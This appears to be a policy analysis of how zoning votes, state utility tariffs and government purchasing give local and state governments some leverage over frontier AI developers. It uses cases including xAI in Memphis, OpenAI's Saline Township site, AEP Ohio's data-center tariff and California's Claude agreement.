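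The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. At that rate, one violation lasting a year would bring a maximum of about $45 million, or about $1.2 billion if a judge counted each of the 27 turbines separately. The actual total would depend on when each turbine ran, and judges rarely award the maximum. The plaintiffs also want the court to stop xAI from running turbines without permits and to order better pollution controls, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. An order to shut down turbines would directly limit xAI's computing, which nothing in SB 53 can do.

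xAI has since had trouble over water as well. In November, Mississippi regulators alleged that a subsidiary had started building a data center in Southaven without the necessary water permits. The company was cooperating, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026). The possible fines total $6.1 million, as *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026) reports. That is six times the maximum for one violation of SB 53, but still very little for a company of this size. Twice in air permitting, and allegedly again here, xAI built first and dealt with the permits afterward. For a developer in a race, a late fine may cost less than waiting.

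In Memphis, the council acted only after xAI announced a fourth data center in August 2026, on land the company already owned. *Memphis Wants to Hit Pause on Musk's Data Center Boom* (Blackmore, 2026) reports that city leaders learned of the project after the fact and wanted time to set ground rules. Smiley cosponsored a one-year pause on new construction, which wouldn't have closed existing data centers. *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk's xAI calls 'home'* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the proposal passed its first stage on August 18. By October the proposed pause had grown to 18 months, and it failed on a 6–6 tie. The council then approved a 135-day pause by 7 to 5 on October 20, which ends in early March 2027 if counted from the vote. The council is using the time to consider zoning standards, which could give it a real choice over later projects.

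### OpenAI and Oracle in Saline Township

Saline Township is a farming community of about 2,300 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan. In 2025, the developer Related Digital asked it to rezone about 575 acres of farmland for a data center. Unlike Memphis, the township had a clear chance to refuse, and on September 10 its board voted 4–1 against the rezoning.

Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later under Michigan's rule against *exclusionary zoning*. A local government may not completely exclude a lawful use of land if the area has a demonstrated need for it and a suitable place to put it. The rule exists partly to stop wealthy towns from keeping out uses such as apartments and gravel pits. The company argued that the township allowed no place for a data center.

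No court decided whether that was right. Township officials worried about the cost of fighting the case and the risk of losing it, and the board agreed in early October to settle. A judge approved the settlement, called a consent judgment, on October 15, which allowed the project to go ahead five weeks after the refusal.

On October 30, OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital announced that the site would have more than a gigawatt of capacity and be part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program. The board had voted before anyone publicly confirmed who the users would be. State regulators approved the electricity contracts in December, and the project moved to construction.

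The township did get concessions after its refusal. Related Digital agreed to pay about $14 million, including $8 million for local fire departments, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for a community fund. It also accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels at the property line, a cooling system that reuses its water, and restrictions on expanding the site. The payments were about 0.2% of the project's announced $7 billion cost. Some of these terms may have been on offer before the vote, so it's hard to say how much the township gained by refusing.

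In Augusta Township, in the same county, the board approved a rezoning for a different data center, but residents forced a referendum and voters overturned the decision in 2026. A developer might still sue after a referendum, but voters can't negotiate a settlement or change their minds in a private meeting, as a township board facing a lawsuit can.

### What communities win

Local governments typically get noise limits, water-saving equipment and money. Memphis agreed to spend 25% of its tax revenue from Colossus on neighborhoods within five miles. That share was $3.3 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which implies about $13 million in total tax revenue from Colossus. West Kentucky Star reports that the city proposed to divide the $3.3 million among nine projects, including $1.4 million for home repairs and other housing help and $500,000 to pay workers to clean up the area. The money is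 useful to South Memphis, but repairing homes doesn't reduce smog.

Some communities want rules in place before bargaining starts. Grove City, Ohio, voted in November to require public approval and enforceable standards on community effects for projects above 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry, Ohio, will require financial guarantees from large data-center companies that want certain tax breaks. Jobs are a weaker bargaining point because most of the work is in construction, and a finished data center employs few people for its size.

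OpenAI responded to the election within two days, promising on November 5 to publish construction plans and noise projections before it builds. It also promised to stop asking local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, except narrow ones that protect trade secrets, security details and similar information. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, reports that OpenAI will also publish a "local compact" for each site, with its own terms, an annual update and a contact for residents. OpenAI repeated an earlier promise to cover its electricity and grid costs, and asked lawmakers to limit non-disclosure agreements across the industry. Google and Anthropic have made similar promises about electricity costs.

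The timing suggests that local opposition has some influence on frontier developers as a group, even though few of the November votes concerned their sites. But the promises are voluntary, and residents could enforce a compact only if OpenAI made it a binding contract. The commitments also cover only the building and its neighbors, not how OpenAI trains or tests the models inside.

No known data-center permit includes a condition about model safety, partly because of the law. In *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994), the Supreme Court held that when a government demands property in return for a permit, the demand must have an "essential nexus" with the project's effects and be roughly proportional to them. It later applied the same test to demands for money. A demand for safety evaluations isn't quite a demand for property or money, but state zoning laws usually impose similar requirements.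 A county could meet them much more easily with a noise limit than with a demand to test models for biological-weapons risks, particularly if the developer trains the model in one state and runs it in another.

A voluntary agreement could go further. In a local compact, OpenAI could promise to tell the county's emergency managers about a serious incident at the site, or to let an outside expert inspect its physical security against the theft of models. Communities don't seem to have asked for such terms, and a county planning office has nobody who could judge the resulting reports. The AI Now Institute hopes communities can make sure a data center doesn't serve harmful technology, but although they can refuse the building, they have not shown a way to control its use.

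### Slower, or somewhere else?

Opponents have stopped some projects. Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by the security firm 10a Labs, counted 20 projects worth $98 billion that opposition had blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. Heatmap Pro, a research service, found at least 25 cancellations after local opposition in all of 2025, with combined demand of at least 4.7 gigawatts. The Data Center Watch total includes delayed projects, which may still open. Both counts end before the votes and most of the moratoria of 2026, so the totals are probably much higher now. Neither total separates frontier developers' sites from those used for ordinary cloud computing.

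Local opposition to a data center doesn't always reduce how much the developer can build, as two cases from 2025 show. In August, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data center called Project Blue, which would have used city water. The developer kept the site, outside the city limits, and switched to a design that uses far less water. In October, Microsoft dropped a plan for Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. A few months later, the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant, where Microsoft was already building, approved plans for 15 more Microsoft data centers. Microsoft might have expanded there anyway, but it still had room to grow without Caledonia.

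There are about 38,700 counties, cities and townships in the United States, so a developer refused by one can try many others. The largest developers also use several sites and several landlords. If a company plans to open five 1-gigawatt sites in January and a county delays one of them by six months, the company averages 10% less new capacity over the year than it planned. The shortfall matters, but better algorithms or a rented cluster might make up for it. If chips are arriving late anyway, the delay might have no effect.

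The argument that local refusals slow frontier AI depends on suitable sites being scarce. A gigawatt site needs hundreds of acres, a strong grid connection or a gas pipeline, and often water. If only a few dozen places can meet those needs within two years, each refusal matters much more, and many refusals could force developers to wait. Bans would also spread more easily if residents expected their town to get the data centers that neighboring towns had rejected. The votes of 2026 make the argument more plausible than it was a year earlier, though most of the places that voted probably weren't on a frontier developer's shortlist.

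The evidence so far suggests that local decisions move data centers and win modest concessions more than they restrain developers. Saline Township delayed OpenAI's partners by five weeks, and there is no sign that the disputes in Memphis and Southaven have interrupted xAI's training. Moving a data center does little to make models safer, and it does little harm to safety because SB 53 applies to a developer wherever its chips are. Displacement mainly harms the new neighbors, who may live under a weaker regulator or have less money for lawyers.

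Better data could settle much of this question. Researchers would need a list of every large project that a local government refused or paused, with its intended user, capacity and planned opening date. They could then trace where the user got that capacity instead, how many months later, and under what rules on air, water and noise. Comparing these projects with similar ones approved on the first attempt would show how much delay a refusal causes by itself. The intended user is the hardest item to collect, because developers and landlords often keep it secret until they have their permits. It should become easier to identify if OpenAI keeps its promise on non-disclosure agreements and others do the same.

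## Do electricity rules give states a hold over developers?

A developer that loses a zoning vote can try the next township, but the same utility often serves both townships under the same state commission's rules. Large amounts of power are also harder to find than land. At full load, a one-gigawatt data center needs power equal to about a tenth of the peak demand of AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility.

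State commissions have used this position to make data center operators pay for the power lines and plants they request. They haven't used it to influence how anyone trains a model, and the laws that created them give them little authority to do so.

### Who decides whether a data center gets power

| Body | What it decides | Can it refuse a large customer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility, such as AEP Ohio | Studies the request, offers a contract and builds local lines | Usually only if it lacks capacity; it must generally serve anyone in its territory who accepts the approved terms |
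| State utility commission | Retail prices and contract terms; in many states, whether a utility may build a power plant | Not usually, but it can reject a special contract or a new plant |
| Regional grid operator, such as PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois | Plans the high-voltage network and runs the wholesale market | Not directly, but it can find that the network needs upgrades first |
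| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Approves grid operators' rules and the rates for interstate transmission and wholesale power | No, but its rules affect how quickly a site can connect |

Under the Federal Power Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, while states regulate retail sales, local distribution and power plants. A data center uses the power it buys, so its purchase is normally a retail sale. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) lists three matters that remain under state authority: the terms of retail sales to large customers, which companies may make those sales, and where data centers are located. Texas has even more authority because most of the state is on its own grid, where FERC does not control wholesale sales.

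It isn't clear that anyone is responsible for turning away a data center that the region can't supply. PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may add large data centers only when it can serve them reliably. According to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026), FERC unanimously denied the complaint because the monitor hadn't shown that PJM's rules were unjust or that PJM was breaking them.

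### What a large-load tariff charges for

A utility has to build substations and lines before a data center opens. If the data center never opens, or uses half the power requested, other customers may have to pay for the equipment. A *large-load tariff* moves that risk to the data center through minimum payments, long contracts and deposits.

A utility, rather than the state, came closest to refusing new data centers outright. AEP Ohio stopped taking new data-center requests around Columbus in 2023 because it was running short of transmission capacity. On July 9, 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved a tariff for new data centers by 5 votes to 0, according to its minutes (PUCO, 2025), and ordered the utility to end the pause.

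Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta unsuccessfully opposed the settlement behind the tariff, according to the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). Three of the four train frontier models. The office, which represents households, says the companies' alternative would have shifted more costs onto residential bills.

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets these main terms for new sites of 25 megawatts or more:

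- The applicant must control the land and pay $10,000 to $100,000 for a study.
- The contract lasts for a build-up period of up to four years, plus eight more.
- After the build-up, a large site pays each month for at least 85% of the capacity in its contract.
- A customer without a strong credit rating and a lot of cash must provide collateral worth half of all its minimum charges.
- A customer can leave early only after five years at full capacity, and must then pay three more years of minimum charges.

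The minimum applies to *demand*, the highest rate at which a site draws power during the month, and not to *energy*, the total amount of electricity it uses, which Ohio customers can buy from other suppliers. Suppose a developer contracts for 1,000 megawatts and never draws more than 500.

1. The tariff's formula for large sites starts at 57.5 megawatts and adds all capacity above 75. That comes to 57.5 + 925 = 982.5 megawatts.
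2. The tariff caps the result at 85% of the contract, so the minimum is 850 megawatts.
3. The developer therefore pays for 850 − 500 = 350 megawatts that it doesn't use, and its demand charges are 1.7 times what its actual use would cost.
4. At $10 per kilowatt a month, a round figure chosen only for illustration, the unused capacity costs $3.5 million a month, or $42 million a year.

The old tariff already had a 65% minimum, according to the law firm Vorys. Under it, the same site would have paid for 150 unused megawatts, so the new terms account for $24 million of the $42 million.

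Even the full amount is small for a frontier developer, at 0.6% of the announced $7 billion cost of the data center in Saline Township, Michigan. The collateral could matter more to a small builder. At the same illustrative price, the minimum charges over a 12-year contract would total about $1.1 billion, and a company that failed the credit test would have to put up about $550 million. The tariff therefore puts much more pressure on a builder that doesn't yet have a tenant than on Google or Microsoft.

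### What happened to Ohio's queue

Before the tariff, 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for 30 gigawatts (E&E News, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). Developers of only about 13 gigawatts were willing to pay for a study (The Marietta Times, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026). By February 2026, they had signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts, or 19% of the original total (New Project Media, *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks*).

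AEP Ohio concludes that the tariff filtered out speculative projects. Much of the missing 24 gigawatts probably was speculative, because before the tariff a request cost almost nothing and a builder could file several for one project. But some companies may have taken real projects to other states or decided to generate their own power. The figures don't separate these projects from the speculative requests, and don't show that Ohio kept 24 gigawatts of AI computing from being built.

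The tariff also came late for many sites. New Project Media puts AEP Ohio's total data-center contracts at nearly 18 gigawatts, so about 12 gigawatts came from earlier contracts, and the tariff exempts data centers that already had one. (AEP Ohio says that exemption could change in a pending rate case.)

Ohio's manufacturers dispute both the forecasts and the benefit to other customers. In February, when AEP Ohio's forecast was 13 gigawatts, they said it was still at least 3.3 gigawatts too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. The signed total was more than 7 gigawatts below that forecast. When a forecast is inflated, the region buys generating capacity for data centers that may never open, and everyone shares the cost. The manufacturers' expert witness had warned of "several billion dollars in new costs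 to customers," according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). The dispute is headed to the state's Supreme Court, WOWO reports in *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*.

Utilities across the wider region have since lowered their forecasts. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 megawatts of new generation, mainly for data centers. After the forecasts fell, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought it might need as little as 630 megawatts, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.

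### Other states' terms

Large-load tariffs are spreading, but Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that one complication is how utilities make money. A regulated utility earns a return on what it builds, so it has a reason to welcome a customer that needs a lot of new equipment.

Virginia has more data centers than any other state. Its largest utility, Dominion, proposed a separate rate class, with 14-year contracts, for customers of 25 megawatts or more, according to the research institute EPRI. The state commission approved the class in November 2025, to start in 2027. Customers must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for, and at least 60% of the generating capacity. AEP Ohio has no minimum charge for generation because it only delivers power, whereas Dominion also owns plants. In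 Virginia, a 1,000-megawatt site that used half its contracted capacity would pay for 350 megawatts of line capacity and 100 megawatts of generating capacity that it didn't use.

Texas's Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, regulates more than price for customers of 75 megawatts or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for a study and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state, which helps planners avoid counting one project twice. Sites that connect after 2025 must let the utility cut them off when a power shortage would otherwise black out homes. In an emergency, the grid operator can order large sites with backup generators to run them or reduce demand.

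This is the only one of these rules that lets officials switch off a developer's computers. But its purpose is to prevent blackouts, and the power comes back when the shortage ends. A developer that saves its progress regularly would lose some hours of training and then resume.

Commissions have more say when a single customer needs new power plants. In August 2025, Louisiana's commission voted 4–1 to let the utility Entergy build three gas plants, mainly for Meta's data center in Richland Parish. The plants would generate about 2.26 gigawatts and cost about $3.2 billion. Meta couldn't have run the site as planned without them, so the commission could have blocked that plan. The main dispute was over who would pay for the plants after Meta's 15-year contract ended, since gas plants often last 30 years or more.

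Michigan's commission approved power contracts for the Saline Township site that December without holding a full hearing. The customer must stay for 19 years and pay for at least 80% of its contracted capacity. Both commissions could have delayed a frontier developer's project, and the terms they debated concerned bills and reliability.

### What federal regulators have taken

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told FERC to consider national rules for connecting large customers to the transmission network. State regulators objected because a data center is a retail customer and connecting it had been their responsibility. FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

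On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to defend their rules for large customers or propose better ones. It claimed exclusive authority over transmission service for these customers, including the studies that determine whether the network needs upgrades. It suggested these studies should take 60 to 90 days. It also wants large customers to sign agreements to pay a minimum amount toward the cost of the network, as Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) explains. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order for PJM still didn't settle who pays for network upgrades, according to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

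The orders limit a state's influence over timing, since a utility can't prolong a transmission study to suit local officials. They don't change the minimum payments in Ohio or Virginia. According to the law firm White & Case, FERC expressly declined to claim new authority over the connections. States would lose the most if FERC claimed that authority later. They could still set the price of power but would have much less say over when and how a site connects.

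On October 9, FERC rejected a PJM proposal to cut power during shortages to new large customers that hadn't brought their own generation, partly because it intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The proposal somewhat resembled the Texas law. The commissioners wrote that federal law leaves retail sales "to the states alone," according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). Ohio or Virginia could presumably adopt a similar rule for its own retail customers.

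Grid operators filed their new proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That may produce better plans, but a year is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind for customers alone.

### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid some of these rules by building its own power plant or putting its data center beside an existing one. If the site isn't connected to the grid, the utility's tariff doesn't apply and the grid operator has no connection to study. The developer still needs a place for the plant, a fuel supply and air permits. xAI is now in a dispute over air permits in Mississippi.

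Powering a site without the grid is expensive. At the price of Entergy's Louisiana plants, one gigawatt of gas generation would cost about $1.4 billion before fuel, and a site without grid backup also needs spare turbines in case one fails. A developer wouldn't spend that much just to avoid $42 million a year in charges for unused capacity. Developers mostly do it to get power sooner when the grid can't serve them for several years.

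Many developers want both their own generators and a grid connection. In December 2025, FERC told PJM to create new services for data centers that share a connection with a power plant. One service lets data centers connect before network upgrades are finished if they accept interruptions, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. But they can't use the network as a free backup. PJM used to let customers subtract unlimited on-site generation when it calculated their transmission charges, but FERC has since accepted a 50-megawatt threshold, National Law Review reports. AEP Ohio also requires customers with their own generators to install equipment that instantly cuts their demand if those generators fail.

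States also keep a good deal of control over electricity. They decide where power plants go and who may sell power. So in a state where one utility has a monopoly, a gas company that built a plant next to a data center might not be allowed to sell power to the data center. Mondaq's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location* notes that states also decide which plants may serve such a site. Some states have loosened these rules. New Hampshire, for example, passed a law in 2025 that exempts off-grid power providers from utility regulation.

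The cost of leaving the grid roughly limits what a commission can demand. A developer will accept a bigger deposit or a longer contract if the alternative is building a $1.4 billion power plant, but it might build the plant if the commission asked for control over its research.

### Could a commission ask about model safety?

FERC calls itself "a creature of statute," and so are state utility commissions. Their statutes usually require them to keep rates reasonable and service reliable, and to treat similar customers alike. Many also mention the public interest, which sounds broad enough to include the risks of AI.

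The Supreme Court read that phrase narrowly in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). Civil-rights groups had asked FERC's predecessor to prohibit job discrimination at the companies it regulated. The Court held that "public interest" in the power and gas statutes meant an interest in plentiful energy at fair prices, and didn't authorize the commission to promote the general welfare. The commission could consider discrimination only where it affected that interest, for instance if a utility tried to pass the cost of losing a discrimination lawsuit on to its customers. The ruling doesn't bind state courts interpreting state statutes, but they would probably reason much the same way about a commission that denied power to a developer because of weak safety testing.

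The rule that similar customers must be treated alike is another obstacle. Ohio's manufacturers called the data-center tariff discriminatory because it singled out one industry. PUCO answered that data centers "pose a different type of risk" to the power system (quoted by EPRI). To charge more to developers with poor safety plans, a commission would need evidence that they cost the grid more, and there is no obvious reason they would.

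Some safety questions overlap with a commission's ordinary work. Anyone who took control of a gigawatt data center could destabilize the grid by switching its demand on and off, so a commission could reasonably require good cybersecurity for the systems that manage a site's power. It could also ask whether a developer facing huge claims after an accident could still pay its bills, though it would probably respond by requiring more collateral rather than more testing.

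Electricity records might help other officials judge whether a developer's account of its computing is plausible. On chips common in 2024, a month-long training run that just reached SB 53's threshold would draw about 200 megawatts continuously. Officials couldn't tell from a meter whether the power went to training or to answering customers' questions. An attorney general would need a subpoena or a new law to use the records for such a check.

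A legislature could go much further by changing what a commission must consider. Massachusetts did this in 2021, when it added equity and cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions to its utility regulator's priorities. Of the states with a frontier safety law, Illinois may be the best placed to try something similar. Its largest utility, ComEd, told PJM to expect 11 gigawatts of additional large-customer demand by 2040, according to FERC's June order. Illinois could require large developers to have a current safety audit before they sign a contract with a utility. That would seriously threaten a developer that had already built in Illinois, but one that hadn't could sign with a utility in Indiana instead.

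## Can public purchasing set terms for developers?

An agency that wants to buy a model can ask the developer whatever it likes, including how it tests its models, which a utility commission has no authority to ask. The developer can refuse to answer and give up the sale, so what a government gets as a buyer depends on its bargaining power. Most cities and states have little of it with a frontier developer.

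### How an agency buys AI

Suppose a city wants a chatbot that answers questions about building permits. Most agencies would go through roughly these steps:

1. Staff decide what the tool should do and how much harm a wrong answer could cause.
2. The city sends sellers a questionnaire. This is the best time to ask for test results, because several sellers are still competing.
3. Lawyers negotiate the contract. They can limit what the seller does with the city's data, require prompt notice of incidents, and add a right to end the contract.
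4. Staff monitor the tool. If the contract allows it, they can ask for new test results whenever the seller replaces the underlying model.
5. The contract comes up for renewal, and the city can ask for better terms or change sellers.

San Francisco has planned a scheme, described in sf.citi's *Emerging Technologies RFP*, in which prequalified firms compete for short, cheap pilots that can lead to longer contracts. A pilot lets the city test a product itself and rely less on the seller's answers.

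The last step may come too rarely to be much use. The Federation of American Scientists warns that some contracts last a decade or more, long enough for several generations of AI models. It wants states to require sellers to complete a fact sheet before they can win or renew a contract.

### San Francisco's inventory

San Francisco requires its departments to list the AI they use and answer 22 questions about each tool, including questions about training data, accuracy, tests for bias, and incident monitoring. San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 288-24* (2024) added these rules to the city's Administrative Code as Chapter 22J.

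As passed, the ordinance puts duties only on city officials. A vendor is the natural source for the first 16 answers, but it is "anticipated but not required" that departments will get them from the vendor. The City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)* (2025) overstates the chapter by describing it as requiring answers from "departments and vendors."

The ordinance also exempts tools used solely for internal cybersecurity, or for internal administration that doesn't affect anyone's rights or a department's decisions. If a department leaves out a tool it should have listed, anyone can complain, and the department has 30 days to correct the list. After that, the Board of Supervisors must schedule a hearing, but the ordinance sets no fine.

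The city published the inventory in January 2026 and still called it preliminary. An opinion piece in The Voice of San Francisco criticized the inventory for giving little information about how AI was changing public services. Even a complete inventory would mainly help residents hold the city to account, because it wouldn't set terms for the city's vendors.

Governments often don't know what AI they have. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state found six high-risk systems in use, a year after reporting none. An agency can't monitor a system, or ask for better terms at renewal, if it doesn't know the system is there.

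### The GovAI Coalition's common terms

San José tried to get more information from sellers by working with other governments. Companies had hesitated to answer the city's questions about privacy and data use, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Other agencies had the same trouble, and about 50 of them met in November 2023 to form what became the GovAI Coalition. The coalition had more than 150 members in March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), and now has over 600.

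The GovAI Coalition offers buyers two main tools. Its *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a questionnaire with 23 open-ended questions for sellers on topics such as training data, performance and independent evaluations. Its vendor agreement is a legal addendum that an agency can attach to its contract to set standards for an AI system.

The GovAI Coalition doesn't require its members to use the same contract terms. It invites agencies to "borrow, edit, and adopt" its templates, so a seller that dislikes a clause can ask each city to remove it. The coalition serves more as a source of good contract language than as a group of buyers who bargain together.

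*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the questionnaire works, using scores for 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale and interviews with 19 people who sell AI to governments or buy it for them. Sellers explained what their products were for fairly well, but 22 of the 39 FactSheets got the lowest score on training data. One seller wrote only that it had collected its dataset "with proprietary methods." Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, including 18 that named a measure but gave no number.

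Sellers had reasons to be vague. The coalition keeps a public registry of completed FactSheets, so competitors can read the answers, and some sellers treated the form as advertising. The coalition mostly checks FactSheets for completeness, not accuracy. A sample of 39 is small, but the same gaps appeared across many kinds of product.

These results suggest the Federation of American Scientists' proposal wouldn't be enough by itself. Sellers already have to complete a FactSheet to join the coalition, so a mandatory form would help only if agencies were willing to reject poor answers. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation and following it with pilots or independent audits.

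### Buying through another company

Many agencies that use a frontier model have no contract with its developer. San Francisco makes Copilot Chat available to all its staff, according to the city's *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines*. Copilot is a Microsoft product that relies heavily on OpenAI's models. The city can negotiate with Microsoft or a reseller, but OpenAI has made no commitments to the city.

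A city can also acquire AI without making a new purchase. It may sign a general software contract, called a master agreement, and the supplier may add AI features later. The city then has no obvious point at which to send a questionnaire. *Key Considerations for Responsible AI Procurement in the Public Sector*, a report based on interviews with public staff and procurement experts, discusses these add-on features separately.

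A city could require its supplier to get the same promises from the company that made the model. That might work if the supplier is Microsoft, but a software firm with 30 employees usually has to accept a developer's standard terms. Several sellers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they couldn't describe the training data of models they had built on, because they didn't have the information. Some suggested the FactSheet should offer ready-made answers for popular models, since "everyone is using GPT."

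The transparency reports that SB 53 requires could help a small seller, which could link to them in its FactSheet, but the buyer would learn only what was already public.

### California's order on AI vendors

California already requires bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they offer, including AI from subcontractors, and it can reject a bid that seems too risky. Governor Gavin Newsom tried to go further in March 2026. His *Executive Order N-5-26* gave two departments 120 days to recommend new certifications in which companies that want to sell to the state would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias, and civil rights violations.

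The order also asked for ways to stop agencies from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. A third part covers companies that the federal government newly designates as supply-chain risks. If California's chief information security officer considers a designation improper, the state will issue guidance so that agencies can easily keep buying from the company.

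Commentators disagree about the significance of California's executive order on AI procurement. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* argues that the order "has finally given AI guardrails teeth," while Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls it "legally modest in its ambition." The second view seems closer to the text, since the order only asked for recommendations about certifications. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) adds that the order lacks the force of law and doesn't tell agencies to reopen existing contracts.

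The recommendations were due on July 28. In September, Newsom issued a second AI order that began with a long list of his administration's work on the subject. It mentioned the March order but no certification resulting from it.

California's September order addressed frontier safety through legislation rather than purchasing. Newsom asked for advice on amending state law to place independent evaluators inside developers' laboratories and to make companies report more incidents in which they lose control of a model. These amendments would bind every large developer, whether or not it sold anything to California.

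In June 2026 California made its largest known deal with a frontier developer, an agreement with Anthropic that lets state departments buy its assistant, Claude, at half price. Cities and counties get the same discount, along with free training and technical help. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) quotes the state's chief information officer on using its purchasing power to get new tools "fast and for the best price." The announcement mentions no test results, incident notices or other safety terms, though the contract may include some.

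The deal may even make oversight harder. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports under SB 53, uses Claude to help find and fix flaws in state software. So does the Department of Technology, which recommends changes to the law's definitions. Both agencies now rely on Anthropic, a company they help oversee, although this need not make them lenient.

### How much the money matters

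Few public contracts with frontier developers have a published price. In the best-known exception, the federal government's purchasing agency announced that federal agencies could have Claude for $1 (GSA, 2025). The threat of losing $1 gives the buyer no leverage over the developer, which presumably wants something else from the deal, such as future sales or the prestige of a government customer.

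Larger contracts are also small next to a developer's revenue. In February 2026, Anthropic said its sales were running at $14 billion a year. The table compares that figure with one real agreement and four hypothetical cases, which assume either a discounted price of $15 per employee per month or a round sum for each agency.

| Buyer | Spending per year | Share of $14 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
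| Pentagon, at the ceiling of its two-year, $200 million agreement | $100 million | 0.7% |
| California, with Claude for 250,000 state employees | $45 million | 0.3% |
| 600 agencies spending $100,000 each | $60 million | 0.4% |
| 7,000 agencies spending $100,000 each | $700 million | 5% |
| 700 agencies spending $1 million each | $700 million | 5% |

No fixed share of revenue makes a customer important, but a developer would probably think hard before losing 5%. If each agency spent $100,000, reaching that share of Anthropic's revenue would take nearly 12 times as many agencies as the GovAI Coalition has members, and they would all have to buy from Anthropic and insist on the same terms. Anthropic's sales have grown since the February figure used here, so the number of agencies needed now would be higher.

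The coalition has far more power over smaller companies. Six hundred agencies could decide whether a permit software company survives. None of the nine sellers Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed worked for a firm with more than 200 employees.

A state's leverage depends on how much a term would cost the developer, as well as on how much revenue the contract brings in. A developer may agree to send a state agency incident notices, since each takes only a few hours of staff time, but delaying a model until the agency has tested it could cost far more than the whole contract is worth.

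### When sellers refuse

In the biggest known dispute over purchasing terms, the Pentagon wanted to loosen a developer's limits on the use of its model. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and labeled it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

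Anthropic was therefore willing to lose the Pentagon's business, even under the threat of wider federal exclusion. A city that wanted stricter testing would have much less business to withhold. Public buyers can also weaken one another's leverage. The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) notes that the state made its deal with Anthropic despite the federal label.

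Sellers can also win changes to a buyer's terms before they take effect. GSA's standard language for federal AI contracts, effective October 19, 2026, includes changes that some industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

The clearest change in sellers' behavior at the state and local level is that many now fill in FactSheets. No city or state purchase is known to have changed how a frontier developer trains or tests its models.

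### When a buyer becomes a regulator

If more agencies insisted on common safety terms, they would have a legal advantage over legislators. The Dormant Commerce Clause limits how states may regulate trade, but under the *market-participant rule* it mostly doesn't apply when a state is itself buying or selling. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), for example, the Supreme Court let South Dakota favor its own residents when selling cement from a state-owned plant during a shortage.

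A similar rule can protect states from federal preemption when they act as buyers. In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), the Court let a Massachusetts agency require contractors to accept a union agreement on a cleanup project the agency was running. Federal labor law would have stopped the state from imposing the same agreement on private projects.

The protection weakens when a term covers conduct outside the purchase. In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), Alaska sold timber on condition that the buyer process it in the state. Four justices concluded that Alaska couldn't use its role as seller to control what happened to the timber after the sale. In *Wisconsin v. Gould* (1986), the Court struck down Wisconsin's refusal to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. It treated the policy as punishment for those violations rather than an ordinary purchasing decision.

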